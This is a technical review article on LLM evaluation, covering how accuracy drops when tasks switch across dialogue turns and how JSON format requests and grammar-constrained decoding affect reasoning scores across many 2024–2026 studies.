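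A model may fail after a switch because it doesn't know what the user now wants, or because it knows but can't act on it. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request after each turn, and a second model judged the answer. GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches. At each turn, they also gave GPT 5.5 a reminder listing the current goal and every condition that applied. With two task switches, its database score rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% in isolation. Most of the loss from switching therefore came from failing to work out the request, and the remaining gap was five problems.

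Some of the failures after a task switch may occur because the request is ambiguous, even to people. A user who switches tasks expects some earlier conditions to carry over and others to lapse, but does not always say which. The checks by GPT 5.1 showed that the final problem could be solved from a list of its conditions, but not that a careful reader could recover that list from the conversation.

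Thinking mode made little difference. Turning it on changed GPT 5.1's dialogue score from 83% to 82% on GSM8K and from 64% to 66% on databases. A reasoning trace might restore steps that a chatty reply leaves out, as in BOULDER, but it doesn't help much if the model reasons about the wrong request. However, this test covered only one model.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, also separates keeping track of details from noticing that the task has changed. It ran nine models through 490 conversations with a simulated user. Each model passed at least 87% of the time when it had to keep facts and constraints up to date despite distractions. When the user gradually enlarged a request, or pressed on with details of a plan that no longer made sense, the average pass rate was about 25%.

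In one conversation, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet grows to include barcode scanning, live synchronization between shops and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a schedule to build it all within a couple of months. The model passes only if it rejects the schedule. When the researchers put all the user's information into one prompt, models passed many of the cases they had consistently failed. However, the pass marks depend on written judgments about what a good assistant should do, so they measure reasoning accuracy less directly than checking an answer such as $300 does. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test and don't claim that such conversations are common.

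### Why the two studies disagree

Receiving information late hardly hurt GPT 5.5's performance on GSM8K problems in Tack and colleagues' test, but the models in Intent-Eval scored about 30 points lower when GSM8K problems were spread over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% to 77%. The difference between the two results is hard to attribute to the choice of models, since both tests included strong systems from 2026.

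Intent-Eval reveals every piece of a problem separately, while the test of late information had only two later disclosures. Intent-Eval also keeps the original experiment's passive user, who doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* attributes part of the loss to this lack of correction. Tack and colleagues' user doesn't correct the model's assumptions either, but leaves it fewer missing details to guess. The two studies also selected different problems, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

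The two studies differ more on database tasks, where the average loss is 53 points in Intent-Eval and 9 in the other study. Five of Intent-Eval's eight models, from Gemma 4 26B up to Claude Sonnet 5, solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in the plain dialogue.

 

Models that different rarely get such similar scores, which suggests that something in the procedure kept their scores at this level. In the original sharding experiment, more than a year earlier, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored between 42% and 46% on the same kind of database task. Checking whether the five models solved the same 45 tasks would test this directly, but the published scores don't show which tasks each model solved. The actions tasks give another reason for doubt, because Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of all eight models in the plain dialogue, at 56%, compared with 51% for Sonnet 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6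 Luna.

Training can raise this level, however. Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 4 26B and raised its database score from 42% to 64%. In *Found in Conversation*, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 38.5% to 82.2% on sharded database tasks. The dialogues must therefore contain enough information for far more than 45 correct queries. More likely, models without this training share a tendency that the scoring penalizes, such as returning an extra column or answering the last message without repeating the full query. This is an inference, since neither study examined the failures this way.

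Scoring only the final reply makes such habits costly, whereas Laban and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer at any turn.

Intent-Eval also lacks the earlier experiment's single-message control for rewording. Its isolated version uses the benchmark's original wording, so the 36-point gap combines the effects of new wording and separate turns. If rewording lowered scores as much here as it did there, it would account for about 4 of the 36 points. The token limits would instead narrow the gap, because models had 1,000 tokens for an isolated reply and 4,096 for each reply in dialogue.

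Tack and colleagues may have made their database dialogues unusually clear. They wrote the user's messages from the correct query, with one sentence for each filter and another for the output the query should return. Together, these sentences come close to describing the correct query, while the original question may be vaguer. The added clarity could hide part of the loss caused by the conversation, so 9 points may be too low, just as 53 is probably too high.

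Both papers acknowledge that their users are simpler than real ones. Intent-Eval changes one requirement per task and leaves interacting requirements to later work. Tack and colleagues note that their users' messages are uniform in style, that each turn contains a single change, and that they can check only the last answer.

### Code holds up better

Some recent models score only slightly lower when a programming task arrives in pieces. In Intent-Eval, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96% in isolation and 93% in the plain dialogue, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 98% and 95%. Both stayed at 85% or above on programming in all four kinds of dialogue, although their database and actions scores were below 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational coding may explain this.

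The changes in these tasks were also easy to carry out, because they affected only the function's name and not what it computed. Even so, one model's score fell from 99% to 44% after an accepted name change. Robustness to a new name is weak evidence that a model could rework a program after a change to its logic.

In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took five changes in program behaviour from real software projects and, for each, wrote several conversation histories that led to the same final requirements. In one project, a program had to report an error if a required password or key was missing, but accept a missing optional one. One history stated this directly, while another began with a request for the old behaviour and then replaced it. Other histories repeated the requirements, split them over several messages, or added a temporary request and cancelled it. Seven models, each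 run in two coding programs, received the whole history before starting work.

The average success rate was 78.8% with the direct statement and 78.7% with the other histories. It was no lower when requirements were replaced (81.1%) or cancelled (80.3%). These averages are imprecise because there were only five tasks, but they show no sign of a large general loss from changed or withdrawn requirements. The models had no half-finished program from an earlier turn to build on, which may have made the changes easier to handle.

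Wu and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, of 100 cases in which a model succeeded with the direct statement, 35 failed with at least one of the four other histories. Plain repetition had the most failures, 19, compared with 13 for cancellation and 8 for replacement. But each case had four further chances to fail, and a 10% chance of failure on each attempt, whatever the history, would produce about 34 such cases. The study does not include four more runs of the direct version, which would show how many failures the history adds.

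## Answering in a required format

A format rule restricts only the model's reply, whereas in the dialogues so far the model often had to answer before it had the whole problem or after the problem had changed. Developers need such rules so that a program can find the answer in a fixed place in the reply. They can request the format in the prompt, use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, or do both. Either method could lower accuracy, and the early studies didn't separate their effects well.

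### The early dispute over JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked models for step-by-step reasoning and an answer, either in plain text or as JSON. Some JSON prompts specified the fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and others just asked for JSON. These were the accuracies on GSM8K, in percent, averaged over several wordings of the prompt:

| Model | Plain text | JSON, fields specified | JSON, fields left open |
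|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 49.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 48.9 | 64.7 |

Claude's score fell sharply, largely because 60% of its JSON replies on this task were malformed. GPT-3.5 made almost no syntax errors but still lost 27 points.

Scores fell further in JSON mode, a setting in which the service ensures that the reply is valid JSON. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% in plain text and 1.8% in JSON mode. Every JSON-mode reply gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

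JSON often helped on classification tasks. When Gemini had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, its accuracy rose from 41.6% in plain text to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format restricted the model to the permitted answers.

Will Kurt, replying in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding software, objected that the prompts were not equivalent. The plain-text prompt described the expected reply, while a JSON-mode prompt said only "You must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, the fields or which tool. Kurt wrote a prompt that named the fields and included a worked example, then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B. With constrained decoding, the model scored 78% on GSM8K, against 77% without it. The scores were 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking swapped objects.

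These differences are small. On the 150 last-letter questions, a difference of four points is six answers. The 73% on that task also comes from a prompt that already asked for JSON, so the comparison shows that blocking did no harm but doesn't measure the effect of asking for JSON. Kurt's objection is strong against the JSON-mode results but weaker against the results in the table, because those prompts did ask for JSON and, in the middle column, named the fields.

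Later tests found smaller effects. When Tam and colleagues used a newer OpenAI service that enforces a given schema, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on last letters. Independent tests in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024) also found losses for GPT-4o-mini on some tasks, but the result for Gemini 1.5 Flash was less clear.

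### One prompt, with and without blocking

Lee and colleagues tested ten models, six with open weights and four available only as a service. They used 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each (GPQA-Diamond), 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and 500 writing assignments (WritingBench). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. For the mathematics problems, each format puts the reasoning before the answer, which avoids the problem of answers coming first in GPT-3.5's JSON mode.

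Each model answered in free text, then with a format request, then with the same request plus blocking, which separates the cost of the request from the cost of blocking. The table gives each model's average free-text accuracy on the three reasoning benchmarks, and the change in points under each condition, with thinking mode off:

| Model | Free text | Request | Request and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
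| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

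The first six models have open weights. They give 72 combinations of model, task and format. Running each combination with and without blocking gives 144 comparisons with free text. The change was significant in 76 comparisons by McNemar's test, and 72 of them were losses. Chance alone would produce about seven significant changes, split roughly evenly between losses and gains.

Mathematics accounts for 40 of the losses, logic puzzles for 26 and science questions for six. But the science benchmark has fewer than half as many questions as the others, so a drop there has to be larger to reach significance. In the published averages, the request lowered scores by about as much on science questions (3.2 points) as on logic puzzles (3.4).

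Lee and colleagues compared the effects of the request and the blocking using their fullest prompt, which contained a formal description of the format and two examples. They report that the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and that the blocking lowered them by another 1.6. The paper's detailed results give an average drop of 4.7 points for the same request, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, the request lowered scores more than twice as much as the blocking did. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

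Explaining the format more fully did not remove the loss. The fullest prompt included both a description of the format and examples, and two other versions each left out one of these. The average loss from the request across all three versions was 4.2 points, slightly less than with the fullest version.

Blocking had a small effect on average, but large effects in both directions in some cases. For mathematics in JSON, the average loss grew from 6.6 points with the request alone to 11.0 with blocking. For Nemotron's mathematics in LaTeX, the loss shrank from 24.7 points to 4.2.

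Developers use blocking to get replies in a valid format, and it raised the share of such replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Those accuracy figures count right answers even when the format is wrong. A program that discards malformed replies would lose many of the right answers that models gave without blocking, so it could well get more right answers with blocking on.

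In tests on five models, asking for LaTeX also lowered scores for writing quality, by 4.8 to 15.7 points. GPT-5.2 graded the text and might have given lower scores because of the markup itself, so Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had the text graded again. The losses were about the same for most models, although for Qwen3 8B the loss shrank from 13.7 points to 10.1.

### Where the decoder costs more

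Janghoon Lee (2026) points out in *Repair, Not Improvement* that a grammar also determines where the reply ends. The 1.6 points therefore combine the effects of forbidding tokens and stopping the model, and one can raise a score while the other lowers it. In Lee's test of a small model that had to decline when no tool fitted the request, stopping the reply after one line lowered its Korean score by 20.0 points, and also restricting the tokens raised it by 19.5.

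Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found almost the reverse of the split that Lee and colleagues report. He ran three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, five times each, with thinking mode off:

| Model | Free text | JSON request | Request and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

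The request raised scores for two of the three models, while blocking lowered all three scores, by 25.3 points for Llama. Qwen3 8B, which appears in both studies, gained 4.2 points from a JSON request on grade-school problems and lost 9.1 on competition problems. Difficulty may explain this, but the prompts also differed. The ratio of 3.9 to 1.6 is therefore an average over one set of models and tasks, and a developer can't assume that blocking will lower scores less than the request will.

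Verma's first run also produced a misleading free-text baseline. Qwen3 8B scored only 27.2% because thinking mode was on and the model ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. JSON would have looked like an enormous improvement by comparison.

### Shorter replies and lost answers

Asking a model for a specific format often makes it write less. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free and formatted replies to the same questions. The formatted reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

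They then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in free text. The share that became wrong with the format was lowest when reply length hardly changed. It exceeded 40% both where the format shortened replies most and where it lengthened them most. The pattern was nearly the same with and without blocking, which supports the view that much of the lost accuracy comes from how models respond to the request for a format.

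This fits the short, wrong replies in BOULDER's travel dialogues, but it doesn't prove that shortening causes the errors. Difficulty could produce part of the pattern by itself, because hard problems tend to get long free-text replies, which leave more to cut, and a model's answers to them are also more likely to change between attempts.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) varied the space GPT-4o had for reasoning on 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 also draws on. GPT-4o solved 56.3% in free text, 17.0% in JSON with room only for the answer, and 58.7% in JSON that also had a field for reasoning. Losing the space to reason therefore hurt this model far more than the JSON syntax did. Three other models lost about 5 points or less with the answer-only format. Fan asked for the format but did not block tokens that broke it, so these three models may have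 written some reasoning outside the JSON.

### Answering first, formatting later

If the harm comes from having to reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the six open-weight models.

In the two-step method, the model first answers in free text, with no mention of a format, and is then asked to put that answer into JSON or another format. Accuracy was on average 6.8 points higher than when the model gave a formatted answer in one step. It improved significantly in 42 of 72 combinations and fell significantly in two. The method needs two calls to the model and roughly twice as many tokens.

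The two-step scores were about 2 points higher than free text on average, although changing the layout of a finished answer shouldn't improve it. Perhaps the second step sometimes supplied a final answer that was missing or unclear in the free-text reply. Reformatting could also spoil a good answer. When the prompt described the LaTeX format without an example, Qwen3 8B's score on logic puzzles fell from 63.1% in free text to about 27% after reformatting.

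The other remedy is thinking mode, which raised average accuracy by 9.2 points, with significant improvements in 43 combinations and significant losses in 11. Some of this gain is unrelated to formats, because thinking mode also improves free-text answers. For example, it raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on free-text mathematics from 84.0% to 91.9%.

A fairer test of the format's effect leaves thinking mode on in both settings. The gap between free and formatted answers then nearly disappeared, and no model lost more than 3 points on average in mathematics. The format also hardly affected the reasoning traces. Their length depended mainly on the question, and at most 3% of their sentences mentioned anything related to formatting.

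Eight of the 11 losses from thinking mode were on logic puzzles. Even in free text, OLMo 3 7B's score on these puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with thinking on. Its traces may have hit the 8,192-token limit. If so, a higher limit would make thinking mode look safer. Thinking mode didn't close the gap in writing quality either, but the two-step method closed part of it.

Fan got similar results with another two-stage prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89.0% of the hard mathematics problems in free text, 54.3% when it had to fill in a long JSON form as it worked, and 82.0% when it could reason first and fill in the form afterwards.

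A separate step may be unnecessary if the format itself starts with enough space for reasoning. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a study of logical inference, models filled in a schema whose main parts each began with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. However, the schema also required more detailed logical work than the ordinary prompt, which may have offset a small loss from the format.

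### Models that lose nothing, or gain

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed little or no average loss from the request alone. Claude's results were the steadiest, ranging from 0.3 points below free text to 3.3 above it across all tasks and formats. GPT-5 nano, an older model, lost 5.2 points on average, so not all commercial models avoid the loss. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models resist it because of practice with structured output, other training or size, since the companies don't publish those details.

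The largest gains came on logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4 nano scored 7.4 to 13.5 points higher with a format request and Grok scored 1.1 to 11.9 points higher. The researchers checked for scoring faults by examining 100 puzzles per model that the model had solved only with a format. Most of the free-text failures were reasoning errors, in which the model arrived at the wrong person or object. The researchers suggest the template made the models work through the clues more reliably. Neither model showed a similar general gain on mathematics or science.

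Nemotron gained 8.4 points on the same puzzles for a different reason. In free text it tended to begin with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues, so early mistakes spread. JSON has no place for such a table, so the model reasoned in sequence. This gain, like that of OLMo 3.1 32B, which often guessed in free text, shows that the isolated setting can itself be a poor test of what a model can do.

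SmolLM3's small gain on science questions is weaker evidence of better reasoning. Its free-text score was 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a format that made it choose one of the four options could raise the score without improving its reasoning.

GPT-5.4 nano also had the worst result of the study. Its mathematics score was 2.7 points below free text when the prompt asked for XML, and 59.4 points below when Lee and colleagues added blocking. The model stopped doing the calculations and filled the answer field with placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With blocking, it lost 28.7 points in LaTeX but gained 2.2 in JSON. On one XML prompt with blocking, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, so the grammar wasn't impossible to satisfy. The researchers think OpenAI probably trained the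 newer model for JSON in a way that didn't carry over to other formats.

Some formats also lower Claude Haiku's accuracy. Fan's JSON form, which took 1,774 characters to describe, required known values, an approach, and a check of every step. It reduced Haiku's accuracy on hard mathematics from 88.7% to 52.5%, while a prose request for the same content gave 80.7%. Most of the loss came from the 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of the JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192, accuracy rose to 84.0%, and a simpler form with one reasoning field caused no loss. Lee and colleagues used simple forms and the higher limit, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

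Token limits don't explain every loss in Fan's study. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long form, even though none of its replies reached the limit. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's capacity, and that strong models have enough for both. His main example of a strong model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% with and without the form. But Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% in two later runs with the same form. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service. He may be right, but it remains uncertain whether Sonnet can use the form without losing accuracy.

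Fan found that the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% without JSON and 91.0% with it on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. With JSON, the model missed ten problems it had solved without it and solved three it had missed, a difference just short of statistical significance. With thinking mode on, it scored 94.7% with JSON.

### Valid form, wrong answer

Small models show most clearly that correct form doesn't imply a correct answer. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, a size that can run on a phone or laptop. The tasks included two-step arithmetic, tracking objects and simple logic. One version of the prompt asked for JSON, and another used blocking to enforce a schema with room only for the answer:

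| Measure | JSON request | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a usable format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that accepts only valid JSON would receive about as many right answers whether or not the schema is enforced. With enforcement, however, it would receive far more wrong answers that it couldn't detect by checking the format, whereas it could detect a malformed reply and try again.

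The loss was greatest in arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Without blocking, two-thirds of the arithmetic replies had an invalid format, perhaps because the models wrote out working that the answer-only schema would have excluded. The effect varied by model, and SmolLM2 1.7B did better with the enforced schema because it followed the JSON request poorly.

In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries with a date, time, duration, guest and topic. Every entry was valid both with and without blocking, so format validity doesn't explain the drop in correct entries from 91.5% without blocking to 48.0% with it. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model produced a valid entry lasting 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have booked.

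Of the 104 wrong entries with blocking, 102 had only the duration wrong. A general loss of reasoning would probably have affected dates, times and guests as well. The failure looks more like a problem with how this model and the decoder interacted on that one number, so the 43.5-point drop is a poor estimate of how much blocking lowers performance in general. The drop is still a good reason to check the contents of tool calls as well as their form.

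Ray recommends letting a small model reason freely and applying the constraint as late as possible. In a smaller test with four models, accuracy was 26.8% with the enforced answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when the models reasoned freely before giving a constrained answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that after six Qwen models had reasoned freely about the last-letter task, blocking tokens in the final JSON answer raised their accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

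## Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Blocking lowered accuracy sharply in some of these studies and raised it in others. Much of this disagreement comes from whether a right answer in the wrong form counts as correct and whether the blocking also covers the reasoning.

### How a grammar limits the next token

A developer first describes the permitted replies with a grammar, a set of rules such as "a JSON object starts with a brace". The program then repeats four steps for every token of the reply:

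1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, as it always does.
2. A parser compares the reply so far with the grammar and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid reply.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking).
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalizing), and picks the next token from them.

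If P(s) is the model's probability for token s, the new probability is

P′(s) = P(s) / Z if the grammar allows s, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of P over all the allowed tokens. Suppose a reply has to begin with a brace, but the model gives "The" a probability of 0.7, "Sure" 0.2 and the brace 0.1. Then Z is 0.1, and the brace's new probability is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Inside a text field, where nearly every token is allowed, Z is close to 1 and the mask changes almost nothing.

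Blocking invalid tokens works with any rule for picking tokens, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, but the program needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. A model's tokens also don't line up with a grammar's symbols, a problem that *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) addresses. For example, a single token may contain both a closing quotation mark and the brace after it. A crude parser that handles one symbol at a time would forbid this token and make the model write the two marks as separate tokens, a sequence it may rarely have seen in training. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey, lists such unnatural token boundaries as a cause of odd behaviour. It calls a method "minimally invasive" if the model can still produce every valid reply it could produce without the mask.

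### A proof that blocking can't hurt

*Constrained Decoding* proves that blocking invalid tokens can't lower accuracy if the prompt and reasoning trace are the same with and without blocking, and blocking applies only to the final answer. The proof also requires that exactly one sequence of tokens counts as correct and that the grammar allows it.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since the grammar allows the right answer, the mask never removes any of its tokens. It only divides each one's probability by that step's Z, which is at most 1. For an answer of T tokens,

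P′(right answer) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(right answer).

The probability of the right answer rises if, at any step toward it, the mask removes a token the model might have picked. Otherwise it stays the same.

For example, suppose the model writes the right answer with probability 0.6, a wrong answer in the right form with probability 0.2, and malformed text with probability 0.2. If all the malformed text starts with a forbidden token, then Z₁ is 0.8 and the later values are 1. Blocking raises the right answer's probability to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the wrong answer's to 0.25.

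The gain from blocking depends on where the malformed text departs from the grammar. Suppose the right answer is 18, the wrong one is 16, and the malformed text is "16 eggs". The model now starts with 16 in 40% of cases, and the mask takes effect only after that, when it removes "eggs". All the probability that blocking frees therefore goes to the wrong answer, which rises to 0.4. The right answer stays at 0.6, so blocking does no harm but brings no gain.

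### Three kinds of constraint

To test the theory, the researchers ran ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, all with thinking mode off. An eleventh model, Qwen3 32B, only extracted answers from other models' text. The tasks were GSM8K, the last-letter task, a new version of it with eight names instead of four, and problems from the 2026 AIME competition.

A format constraint enforces only the layout, such as a JSON object with an answer field. A validity constraint also enforces what is known about the answer from the task, such as that it must have exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons, here by making it begin with "Let's think step by step."

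When models reasoned freely before giving a JSON answer on the four-name task, the format constraint changed nine of the ten scores by at most 1.2 points. The validity constraint then raised scores by 1 to 17.4 points. Llama 3 8B gained the most, rising from 53.6% to 71.0%, which the paper reports as a 17.4% gain.

The printed examples suggest that the validity constraint mostly corrected copying errors. In one, the model's reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The constraint required a fourth letter, and the model supplied the missing a. In another, the model wrote "h e n e", and the constraint removed the spaces. A scoring program that ignored spaces could achieve part of the gain without blocking tokens, but it wouldn't restore a missing letter.

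The reasoning constraint had mixed effects. It changed GSM8K scores by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On AIME, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, but Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

The wording of the prompt often mattered more than any constraint. Over three descriptions of the eight-name task in JSON, Qwen3.5 9B averaged 41.3% without blocking, with a standard deviation of 29 points, and 60.9% with the format constraint, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Some wordings apparently led the model to ignore the format, and those replies scored zero. A study that used only one of these prompts could have reported a large benefit from blocking or almost none, depending on the prompt.

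### Right answers in the wrong form

In both the proof and the experiments, a right answer in the wrong form counts as wrong. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON without blocking and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. Only 0.2% of its unblocked replies had the required form, so the gain came from correct formatting rather than better arithmetic.

One common fault was to wrap a complete JSON object in a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code. Many programs strip these marks. The researchers concede that counting such replies as failures may seem harsh, but argue that a developer who accepts the fence should include it in the grammar. That is sound advice for building a product, but the strict rule can hide the harm that blocking does to reasoning. If a fenced reply has the right answer and blocking leads the model to a wrong one, both count as failures.

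Consider a scorer that accepts any form, and suppose the forbidden form starts with a forbidden token:

| Reply | Probability without blocking | Probability with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in a forbidden form | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right, in the allowed form | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, in the allowed form | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A strict scorer would report that the same blocking had doubled accuracy, from 0.1 to 0.2.

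A small test in the same paper comes close to this situation. Four models had to label film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting them to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The researchers then forbade both words and allowed five alternatives for each, such as "good" and "bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, although each model could still express the right judgment. The researchers consider the result promising for filtering prohibited content, but it also measures how much accuracy falls when a model can't give the right answer in its usual way.

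The scoring rule also explains much of an apparent contradiction with Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, who conclude that blocking does most of the damage. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500. The JSON format had a field for steps and another for the answer. These are the averages of their published scores:

| Condition | Right, in any form | Right and in valid JSON |
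|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.8% | |
| JSON request | 48.7% | 27.6% |
| Request and blocking | 29.0% | 29.0% |

If correct answers count in any format, blocking invalid tokens lowers accuracy by 19.7 points on average, and by 9.4 to 27.6 points for individual models. If they count only in valid JSON, blocking raises average accuracy by 1.4 points, and no model loses more than 0.4 points. The strict and lenient scores for the request come from separate comparisons, which appear to use the same prompt.

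Asking for JSON without blocking invalid tokens looks nearly harmless because the models often failed to comply. About 21 of the 48.7 points came from right answers that weren't in valid JSON. Blocking made the models comply, but they solved fewer problems. That loss would affect a person reading the replies but not a program that accepts only JSON.

Scoring can't explain everything, though. Lee and colleagues also accepted answers in any form, and on the same 500 problems, blocking lowered their six open models' JSON scores by only 4.4 points. Most of their models were newer and may have been better at reasoning inside a format, but no experiment has tested this.

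### When blocking reaches the reasoning

If a JSON object includes a field for reasoning steps, the mask also constrains the reasoning, so the trace may change and the proof no longer applies. *Constrained Decoding* describes three cases. If the grammar excludes all reasoning that leads to the right answer, accuracy falls to zero. If it allows only reasoning that leads there, accuracy rises to 100%. Real grammars exclude some good reasoning and some bad, so accuracy can rise or fall.

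Reddy and colleagues suggest how a mask could make the reasoning worse. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. The distortion is 0 when the mask removes nothing and 4.6 when the allowed tokens held only 1% of the probability. A model that would normally begin with "The answer" gives the opening brace a very low probability. Forcing the brace, then a quotation mark, then a field name produces text that the model would hardly ever write, and its later choices may be worse as a result.

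They prove that a small total distortion limits how much accuracy can change, but not that a large distortion does harm. In the proof above, a small Z helps, because dividing by it raises the probability of the right answer. Whether a small Z helps or hurts depends on what the mask removed, which could be malformed text or the start of a sound solution.

The danger is clearest when the format leaves no room for reasoning. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON with a single answer field. It answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. When it could first work through the problem in free text, it correctly answered 14.

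Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that this limit applies to any transformer with a fixed number of layers. One example is deciding whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer without written steps. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can solve only a narrow class of problems that way, and computer scientists generally believe that the route problem isn't among them. If they are right, no such transformer can answer correctly under this grammar for maps of every size. A model allowed to write intermediate steps could search the map one step at a time.

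Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a grammar can restore this ability by allowing a reasoning part before the answer. Their negative result covers only grammars with a finite list of possible replies. They leave open what happens when the number of possible replies is infinite, as in JSON with a steps field of any length. The theorem doesn't imply that a model will fail on a particular small map. It also doesn't conflict with the proof that blocking can't hurt, because in that proof the model has the same finished reasoning in both conditions.

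### Reasoning first and constraining later

These results suggest leaving the reasoning free and masking only the answer. CRANE, Banerjee and colleagues' method, does this with markers. The prompt teaches the model to put formulas between double angle brackets, and the program enforces the grammar only inside them. The researchers tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. The average accuracies were:

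| | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Steps before the answer | 31.6% | 36.7% |

Blocking invalid tokens raised the average in both rows, and raised it more when the model had already reasoned. The scoring was strict about form, so part of the gain came from avoiding syntax errors.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Constrained Decoding*, presents In-Writing, a method that lets the model reason freely until it produces the token that would normally end its reply. The program then makes the model add a short JSON object with the final answer, which takes 5 to 20 more tokens. An earlier version also switched to JSON whenever the model wrote an opening brace. Braces can appear in the middle of a calculation, so this cut some reasoning short and lowered GSM8K scores by more than 30%.

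One comparison applied three ways of extracting the answer to identical reasoning by Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, searching the text for a phrase such as "answer is:" scored 66.2%, having a larger model read the text scored 74.7%, and In-Writing scored 77.9%. On a task about people swapping objects, the three methods scored 1.0%, 27.0% and 39.2% respectively. Because only the extraction method differed, a free-text baseline that relies on a fixed phrase can make blocking look far more helpful to reasoning than it is.

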